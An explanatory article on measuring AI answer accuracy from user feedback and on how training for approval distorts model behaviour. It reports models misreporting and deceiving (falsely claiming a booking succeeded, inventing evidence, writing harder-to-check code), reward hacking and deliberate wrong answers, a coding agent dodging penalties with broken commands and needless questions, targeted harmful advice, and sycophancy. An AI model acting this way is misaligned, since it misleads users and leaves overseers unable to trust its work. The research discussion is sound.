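With the overall f of 0.6, the formula gives the right total, but its estimates for easy and hard questions differ by only six points, while the true figures differ by 40. Confidence set this way would make users too cautious about answers to easy questions and too trusting of answers to hard ones, where errors are most common. The company could measure t and f separately for each level of difficulty, but it would need more labelled answers and would first have to know which questions are hard.

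### Adding an audit sample

Instead of relying on old values of t and f, a company can compare approval with correctness in a fresh audit sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining a small, reliable sample with a large amount of cheap but possibly biased data. For user feedback it becomes

accuracy = approval rate among all answers − (approval rate in the audit − share correct in the audit).

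The part in brackets is the amount by which approval overstates correctness.

Suppose users have judged a million answers and approved 81% of them. The company audits a random 500 of these answers. Users had approved 400 of the 500 (80%), but experts find that only 345 are correct (69%). Approval therefore overstates correctness by 11 percentage points, and subtracting these from 81% gives an estimated accuracy of 70%. If f, the share of wrong answers that users approve, later rose to 0.7, a new audit would show a gap of about 14 points, and the estimate would stay near 70%.

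Whether the million verdicts make the estimate more precise depends on how well users judge. The approximate 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of (approval − correctness) / n + variance of approval / N),

where n is the number of audited answers and N is the number with feedback. When N is large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the audit. If approval and correctness often disagree, the first variance can be larger than the variance of correctness itself, and the company would do better to ignore the feedback.

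A weight λ (lambda) solves this problem:

accuracy = share correct in the audit + λ × (approval rate among all answers − approval rate in the audit).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and 0 gives the audit alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the cheap data is biased. The analyst can therefore choose the λ that gives the narrowest interval. In the example this is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 69.4%.

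Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for all these methods. With 500 audited answers, a million verdicts, an accuracy of 70% and t = 0.9, they produce these margins of error:

| Method | Users approve 60% of wrong answers | Users approve 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | ±4.0 points | ±4.0 points |
| (a − f) / (t − f), with t and f from the audit | ±10.7 points | ±3.3 points |
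| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.3 points | ±2.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | ±3.8 points | ±2.5 points |

A million verdicts improve the estimate about as much as auditing 70 more answers would for the users who approve 60% of wrong answers, and about as much as auditing 750 more for the more discerning users. The inversion formula does so badly in the first column because it uses the audit only to estimate t and f, and ignores how many audited answers were correct.

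The method has saved a lot of labelling where the data used to supplement people's labels was good. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to test whether more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. They needed people to label 189 images when they also used a computer's classifications of the other images, compared with 449 when they didn't.

### What the audit requires

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) set out the method's conditions in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. The audited answers must be a random sample of the answers the estimate is meant to cover. A company that audited only complaints, or only answers its experts found easy to check, would measure the wrong gap. Song and colleagues show that when the chance of having a label depends on the label itself, every method is biased, including using the audit alone.

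The calculation also needs a feedback value for every answer it covers, and most answers have no rating. If the company draws its audit from rated answers, it learns only how accurate those are. It could instead audit a random sample of all answers and count every unrated one as, say, half an approval. This would give an unbiased estimate of the whole system's accuracy, but with ratings on only 1% of answers, the feedback would add almost nothing to the audit.

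A company might fill gaps in user feedback with a reward model's predictions of what users would have said. It must not train the reward model on the audited answers, because the predictions would then fit those answers unusually well and the company would underestimate the error on all the others. Song and colleagues found that this mistake, known as double-dipping, produced confidence intervals that were too narrow.

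Even a good estimate of average accuracy doesn't give the right confidence for a particular answer. If the company split its 500 audited answers into ten bands of stated confidence, each band would have about 50 answers, and the margin of error for a band's accuracy would typically be 13 percentage points. Fitting Platt scaling to all 500 labels would usually work better, because it estimates only two numbers.

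### Learning from logged outcomes

Some systems can record whether a decision was right without an expert's help. If a support system sends a customer's message to the billing department and the department sends it back, the decision was wrong, but the return doesn't show which department was right. Researchers call such records logged bandit feedback because they contain the result only for the option the system chose, just as a gambler choosing among slot machines (one-armed bandits) sees the result only for the machine he plays.

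Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, trained small language models on logged feedback. One task was to sort bank customers' messages into ten categories, and another was to label short texts with one of six emotions. The model assigned a probability to each option and picked one, and the log recorded only whether the choice was right.

According to Yuan, developers commonly train on the successes and discard the failures. Yuan's method, Chosen-Action Proper Scoring (CAPS), trains on both. It adjusts the model to reduce the Brier score for the chosen option, (outcome − probability of the chosen option)². A success therefore raises the option's probability and a failure lowers it. The results below are for the smaller of two models, after 5,000 logged choices.

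| Training | Bank messages: accuracy | Bank messages: calibration error | Emotions: accuracy | Emotions: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 6.3 points | 54.0% | 25.1 points |
| Calibration map only | 85.1% | 2.0 points | 54.0% | 2.4 points |
| Successes only | 90.5% | 7.8 points | 61.5% | 25.6 points |
| Successes and failures (CAPS) | 93.1% | 2.5 points | 82.7% | 4.6 points |
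| The right option for every text | 94.6% | 2.2 points | 87.1% | 4.1 points |

Training on successes alone improved accuracy but left the model overconfident. On the bank task, if a company let a model act only when its confidence was at least 95%, the model trained on successes would handle 91.6% of messages and get 5.8% of those wrong, while the CAPS model would handle 74.3% and get 1.4% of those wrong. Including the failures in training mattered even more on the emotion task, where more than half of the logged choices were wrong. A simple calibration map fitted to the logged outcomes produced the lowest calibration error on both tasks, but it couldn't improve the model's choices.

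These outcomes were all true. Yuan also tested the effect of false outcomes by reversing 10%, 20% or 30% of them at random. With 20% reversed, t is 0.8 and f is 0.2, and the model learned to state roughly the confidence that a = ct + (1 − c)f predicts. Its calibration error rose to 16.4 points, and applying the inverse formula reduced the error to 5.1. With 30% reversed, the inverse formula reduced the error from 21.4 points to 6.8.

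When 30% of the outcomes were reversed, long training also made the model memorize the false outcomes, and its accuracy fell to 73.4%, lower than before any training. Yuan avoided this by setting aside a tenth of the log and keeping the version of the model that best predicted the outcomes in that tenth.

Users' verdicts would be a much harder test. Yuan simulated the feedback from labelled datasets and knew the exact share of outcomes that were false, which a company would have to estimate with an audit. The reversals were also random, whereas users tend to approve the same convincing errors. Even with 30% of outcomes reversed, t − f was 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the users who approve 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. CAPS can work without experts' labels only if the logged outcomes reliably show whether the choice was right, which a thumbs-up often doesn't.

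### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A calibration map corrects confidence after training, but developers can also change the training that makes models overconfident. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students taking an exam. Most tests of AI models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better on average than saying "I don't know". Developers use these tests to choose between models, so they favour models that guess.

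Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a correct answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses k points and "I don't know" scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being correct is above k / (1 + k). A penalty of three points makes the threshold 75%. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), reports a test of this on factual questions with four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

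They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered accuracy, so a developer would have had reason to reject it. When the question stated the penalty, the safeguard raised every model's score.

Scoring answers by users' approval can reward guessing even more than an exam does. If users approve of 60% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a 63% chance of approval. Abstaining would score better only if users approved of "I don't know" more than 63% of the time. That seems unlikely, since the crowdworkers in a study by Hosking and colleagues marked down refusals much more than factual errors.

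Developers can also have a model state its confidence as a number and reward it for calibration. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

outcome − (stated confidence − outcome)²,

which is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier score. For a model with a 70% chance of being correct, stating 100% confidence earns 0.40 on average and stating 70% earns 0.49, the maximum. In general, a model that states its true chance c earns c², so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

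The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. Rewarding correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 37 points. The new reward gave 62.1% accuracy and an error of 3 points. A separate model trained to predict which answers were correct did almost as well, with an error of 7 points. On six datasets unlike the training questions, the new reward still left an average error of 21 points, compared with 46 points from rewarding correctness alone.

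The two parts of the reward need the right balance. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that if calibration counts for too much, a model can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose a developer triples the Brier penalty. A model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being correct then earns −0.25 on average if it gives that answer and states 50% confidence. It earns zero if it gives a deliberately wrong answer and states 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with badly balanced rewards did learn to do this on some questions. They also prove that rewards built from the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose don't have this flaw.

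Other researchers have built on the same idea. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward that works like a bet, in which a confident answer wins more if correct and loses more if wrong. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines correctness with the Brier score, as Damani and colleagues do, but also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

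All these rewards require the developer to know whether each training answer is correct. If a developer used thumbs-up ratings instead, the model would get the highest reward by choosing the answer users were most likely to approve and stating the probability of approval as its confidence. If users approved 60% of wrong answers, a perfectly trained model would state 60% confidence in an answer that was certain to be wrong.

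## What happens when a model is trained to win approval

Training on approval changes a model's answers as well as its stated confidence. It reinforces whatever users are more likely to approve, including wrong answers that look right.

The approval rate is pt + (1 − p)f. In the earlier system, where p = 0.7, t = 0.9 and f = 0.6, raising accuracy by one percentage point raises approval by t − f, or 0.3 points. Raising f, the share of wrong answers that users approve, by one point also raises approval by 0.3 points, because 30% of the answers are wrong. Training therefore rewards the two changes equally, but raising f may be much easier. It may only take a more confident tone, whereas getting more answers right can require knowledge that the model lacks.

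The incentive is worse on hard questions. In the previous section's example, half of the answers to hard questions were correct, and users approved 70% of the wrong ones. On these questions, one more point of accuracy raises approval by 0.2 points, while one more point of f, the share of wrong answers that users approve, raises it by 0.5. On the easy questions, where 90% of answers were correct and users approved only 10% of the wrong ones, a point of accuracy raises approval by 0.8 points and a point of f raises it by 0.1.

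Training can also make users approve more of both the correct and the wrong answers, for example by making every answer sound more certain. If users come to approve 95% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, overall approval rises from 81% to 90.5%. Accuracy is still 70%, and the chance that an approved answer is correct falls from 78% to 73%. Any audit from before the training is out of date, because it measured how users judged the earlier model's answers.

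### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and compared people's verdicts on answers the models gave before and after training. One model answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY collection by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve programming exercises from the APPS collection. Both collections come with established solutions or tests, so the researchers knew which answers were correct.

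For the reading questions, the researchers used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in APPS. This reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

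The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the reading answers. These judges had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

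| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved (f) | Verdicts that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The figures for f cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase in f. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

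An increase this large would mislead a company that relied on an old audit. Suppose its model stays right 70% of the time and t stays at 0.9, but f rises from 41% to 65.1%. Approval rises from about 75% to 83%. If the company estimated accuracy from approval using the old f, it would conclude that accuracy had risen to 85%.

Wen and colleagues also looked at why the evaluators made more mistakes. The reading model invented evidence even before training, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence included statistics and quotations that evaluators found convincing. The model's arguments also became more consistent. Before training, some had started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

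After training, the programs were harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer small, separate functions. Evaluators had to rely more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of those tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written before training passed 58% of the tests in APPS and the one written after passed 27%. Evaluators easily found the error in the first because its structure was clear, but they missed the error in the second. They spent slightly longer on programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

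In a control experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for true correctness instead. Accuracy improved, and f rose much less than in the main experiment. This suggests that the problem came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found serious problems with the reading experiment. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 during training. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the questions. The reward models did not receive the passages at all, so they could score an argument only by how plausible it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model picked the same answer letter about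 98% of the time.

They then corrected the reading set-up that used Chatbot Arena votes. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance.

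The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the result.

Wen and colleagues replied within *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that popular training software often shortens texts, and that they had hidden the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. The second point would be more persuasive if the original paper had mentioned it, but the paper presents its methods as standard practice.

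People approved more of the wrong answers after training, so the critique doesn't invalidate the human results. But the reading model had almost no way to earn reward by being right, so the experiment shows what happens when conditions strongly favour persuasion. Some users give feedback under similar conditions. A user who rates a diagnosis or a contract clause may have as little information about its correctness as a reward model without access to the passage.

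The corrected run suggests that training can mainly improve accuracy when the reward reflects correctness. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the run doesn't show what happened to f. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong. The general problem also occurs without shortened passages, as the regretful customers in the *RLHS* shopping experiment show.

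### Training on simulated users

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. One of them, Micah Carroll, had already co-led an experiment on this incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

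In one scenario, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. The users couldn't see the error, and tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims, but the chatbot began to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

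In another scenario, only 2% of the users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The chatbot received a short description of each user. It learned to encourage those 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

An ordinary audit would probably miss this. A random sample of 500 conversations would include about ten with the vulnerable users. Even if the chatbot gave harmful advice in all ten, its measured accuracy would fall by only two points, less than the four-point margin of error for an audit of that size. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language missed it too. Adding safety examples to the training data improved scores on such tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour.

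A language model played the users in these experiments, and the researchers designed the scenarios to reward bad behaviour. Real travellers would eventually discover that they had no ticket, though perhaps only after rating the conversation. The targeting result is more worrying, because a chatbot with memory of past conversations has a lot of information about the person who will rate it. Williams and colleagues point out that models usually have no information about paid annotators and so can't exploit their individual weaknesses.

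*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On one of the paper's benchmarks, the model also made more unverified claims and more true but misleading statements, and it used more vague wording and empty rhetoric.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta has tested this kind of training with real users. Han and colleagues used the reward model they had built from heart reactions to train new versions of the company's chatbot. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

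| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is well beyond chance, but it is a rise from 1 to 1.28 hearts per thousand messages. The smaller increase is much less certain. Its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 19% and is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user can send many.

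The farewells show how literally training can optimize for a reward. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in one reply after another. Another reply in the paper's examples greets a user by saying how nice the chat has been. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and became more cheerful in tone.

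Some of the extra hearts may not even reflect extra satisfaction, as with the cheerful goodbye in the earlier example.

The live test counted reactions and did not measure correctness. The helpfulness score came from another reward model, so the drop in that score doesn't show that the answers became less accurate. Han and colleagues found that the heart model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. Among the most common uses, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where factual accuracy often matters less, so using the same signal to train a medical chatbot would be riskier.

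### Why training can make models more agreeable

Telling users that their false beliefs are true can do harm, while cheerful farewells are mostly a nuisance. This is the best-known form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. It can lower p as well as raise f, because the model gives an agreeable wrong answer instead of a correct one. Models also do this mid-conversation when they yield to users' false corrections, as described earlier.

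Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it more common. In the idealized form of RLHF that they study, the probability of each response after training is proportional to

probability before training × e^(β × reward),

where β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring responses. Suppose a user states a false belief and the reward model scores every response that agrees one point higher than every response that corrects the user. The table shows how often the model would agree.

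| Agrees before training | After weak training (β = 1) | After stronger training (β = 2) | After very strong training (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 17% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 83% |

In this idealized form, training amplifies an existing tendency but can't create one. A model that almost never agrees with a particular false belief is therefore fairly unlikely to start agreeing with it early in training, though strong training can still make it do so. If the reward model scored corrections higher than agreement, the same formula would make agreement rarer.

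Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score agreement with a mistaken user above correction. They used questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or doubted a right one, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions, and the correcting responses a higher average score on the rest. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on the first group of questions and less common on the second, as the theory predicts.

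So people's preferences, as these reward models have learned them, favour the truth more often than not. But a developer who trains on all the questions at once would still make the model worse on a large minority of them. Feedback from users could also favour the truth less often. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be stronger when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. Someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer a response that agrees with it, while an independent annotator may not share the belief.

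### How users respond to agreement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues give direct evidence that people prefer agreeable models. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often on average. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that they were, the models still took their side 51% of the time.

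The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or critical.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, reported 6% to 9% more trust in the model, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In the live chats, the sycophantic model left participants 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Many described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A warmer writing style made no significant difference to how right participants felt, so the effect came mainly from what the replies said.

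These are moral judgements, so the correct answer is open to argument. The first two experiments used a Reddit forum's verdict as the standard. In the live chats, nobody established who had been in the wrong, and the sycophantic model may sometimes have been right. Cheng and colleagues also compared support only with criticism, because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. Some of the lower ratings might therefore reflect a dislike of criticism more than a liking for flattery. Either way, training on such ratings would teach a model to take the user's side.

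### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and more recent data. One of these added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

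The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use, including users' feedback, that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The withdrawn version had flattered users and, according to OpenAI, had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

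OpenAI's "early assessment" is that the thumbs ratings and the other changes in the update may each have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' feedback "likely" amplified the shift because it can sometimes favour agreeable responses. It adds that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates these causes, so nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs ratings contributed. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the same update, OpenAI more simply blames too much attention to short-term feedback.

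The failure of the A/B test is more instructive than the exact cause, because even a well-run test will favor the version that agrees with users if that is the one they prefer. A longer test might have helped if users had tired of the flattery or regretted acting on the advice.

OpenAI said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality as possible reasons to block a model's launch, even when the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In training, it planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should penalize advice that users come to regret, but it won't help with errors they never discover.

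### How developers use feedback now

Despite these problems, developers still use users' feedback, and they have good reasons to. A thumbs-down often marks a real fault, and OpenAI relied partly on users' reactions to discover that its update had gone wrong. Reading complaints to find faults is much safer than rewarding a model for avoiding complaints, because a model rewarded that way can gain by hiding its faults.

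Developers who train on feedback can limit the damage by combining it with other rewards. Suppose users approve a flattering wrong answer 80% of the time and an unwelcome correct one 60% of the time. Training on approval alone then favours the wrong answer. If the developer can check correctness, and gives it a weight of w and approval a weight of 1 − w, the wrong answer receives a reward of 0.8(1 − w) and the correct one receives w + 0.6(1 − w). The correct answer therefore receives the higher reward when w is above one sixth.

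Where developers can't check correctness, they have to balance one imperfect reward against another. Han and colleagues limited the unwanted farewells by trying several reward weights and looking at the results. They suggest it might be better to reward hearts only for responses that also score highly for helpfulness. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing such agreement. In the table above, it is one point, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing. They did not test the penalty in training. It requires software that reliably recognizes even subtle agreement, and a model could learn to agree in ways the software misses.

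Developers of programming tools now make especially heavy use of feedback. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described how it retrains its model, Composer, on users' reactions. The rewards depend partly on whether users keep the model's edits or send a dissatisfied reply. According to Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer*, each round takes about five hours, so the company can release several new versions a day. In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cognition, another maker of coding tools, reports that feedback from real users directly shapes its training.

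Whether an edit survives is probably a better sign of correctness than a heart, because programmers usually run their code. But an edit can survive despite faults that don't show when the code runs, such as the security flaws in the answers that many programmers accepted on Stack Overflow.

Cursor's model also found ways to score better without doing the work. AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026) explains that on hard tasks Composer began to issue broken commands to its tools. Cursor had originally left such failures out of the training data, so they carried no penalty. If the model has a 30% chance of completing a task, and it gains one point for a kept edit and loses one for a dissatisfied reply, an honest attempt earns −0.4 points on average, while a broken command earns zero. The model also put off risky edits by asking needless questions, according to daily.dev's *Improving Composer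 through real-time RL*, a summary of Cursor's account. In both cases, fewer complaints could have looked like progress.

Cursor tests each new version of its model before releasing it, according to Daily Dose of Data Science's *RL course part 13*. Such tests can show whether the model solves fewer of the tasks they contain, but not whether users have become more likely to accept its wrong answers. Measuring that would take a new audit, and Cursor might release several more versions before the audit was finished.

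## Giving users help with checking

The methods described so far take users' judgement as it is. A company can also try to improve it, for example by having a second AI system look up evidence or point out mistakes. Researchers call this scalable oversight, a term for methods that let people, or weaker models, judge answers they could not reliably judge unaided. Much of the interest comes from developers who need better judgements to train their models.

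An experiment on scalable oversight needs a judge who doesn't know the answer, a helper, and an answer key that the judge never sees. Researchers compare the judge's accuracy with and without help. They should also compare it with the helper's own accuracy, because if the helper alone is more accurate than the judge with help, a company could use the helper's verdicts instead. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this design called sandwiching. Non-experts use a model that knows more than they do but less than experts, and try to reach the experts' level. Many later studies replace the experts with a fixed answer key.

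### A fact-checking assistant at Google DeepMind

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested help with checking facts, using 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the answer key. Crowdworkers with no special skill at checking facts judged the same sentences and could search the web. Individually, they agreed with the key 75.1% of the time. Each sentence typically had five or six judges, whose majority verdict matched the key 80.6% of the time.

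The helper was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained as a fact-checker. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors. They used the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. It was right 87.7% of the time, which was more accurate than even the crowdworkers' majority.

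The AI was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the crowdworkers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the crowdworkers' verdict for these 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the other 1,638. The crowdworkers got about 200 of their sentences right and the AI about 1,513, for an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

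In a later round, crowdworkers also saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning, verdict or confidence. Their majority answer was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| One crowdworker | 75.1% |
| Majority of crowdworkers | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
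| AI, with low-confidence sentences sent to crowdworkers | 89.3% |
| The same, with the AI's evidence shown to the crowdworkers | 91.3% |

Together, the crowdworkers and the AI made about 30% fewer errors than the AI alone (8.7% instead of 12.3%), even though the crowdworkers were much less accurate than the AI overall. This worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to where it needed help.

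The last two gains may be somewhat overstated. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so it might work less well on new ones. The round with evidence was also open to people who had taken part before, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. In a fairer comparison, run at the same time with separate groups, individual crowdworkers were right on the 280 sentences 67.3% of the time without help and 73.3% with the evidence, a statistically significant difference.

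### Why verdicts and confidence scores misled people

That comparison included nine kinds of help, which showed different parts of the AI's output. Only the search results with quotations were significantly better than no help.

| What crowdworkers saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
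| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict tended to adopt the verdict whether or not it was right, a tendency called over-reliance. Compared with no help, this help added about 9 points to overall accuracy through the sentences the AI had judged correctly and took away more than 6 points through the sentences it had misjudged. Someone who copied the AI's verdict on every sentence would have been right 60.5% of the time, less often than the people who worked alone.

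Showing people the AI's confidence score did not protect them from this. The AI's confidence was low on all 280 sentences, but people who saw the score with the verdict still did significantly worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. The verdict alone did not cause a significant decline. Jain and colleagues had also warned everyone who received help that it could be misleading. In a further experiment, they offered to double people's pay for reaching 80% accuracy, and those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them.

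Quotations are probably safer because they let people reach their own conclusions. If the AI finds the right passage but misinterprets it, a reader who sees only the passage may still interpret it correctly.

The evidence stopped making a significant difference as the crowdworkers gained experience, perhaps partly because they had learned to find similar evidence themselves. In a third wave, unaided individuals from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave, and on 74.1% of the 280 difficult ones. Showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences to 70.0%. The AI had not changed and was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so people who had become better at the task stood to lose more accuracy by following its advice.

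Sending low-confidence sentences to people still worked in the third wave, where overall accuracy was 90.3% without any help. A company using an assistant like this would have to keep testing it, because its users and models will both change.

### Convincing wrong explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had earlier found a similar problem with ChatGPT's explanations. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. The claims came from a game in which people try to fool one another with statements based on Wikipedia. Some participants received no help, some received ten Wikipedia passages, and some received a verdict with a short explanation from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. The verdicts were right 78% of the time.

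The explanations let people check claims faster than the passages did, with about the same overall accuracy, but wrong explanations misled them. People who read explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for those who read passages and 59% for those without help. They took about one minute per claim, while people with passages took two and a half. When the explanation was wrong, its readers were right only 35% of the time, much less often than people without help.

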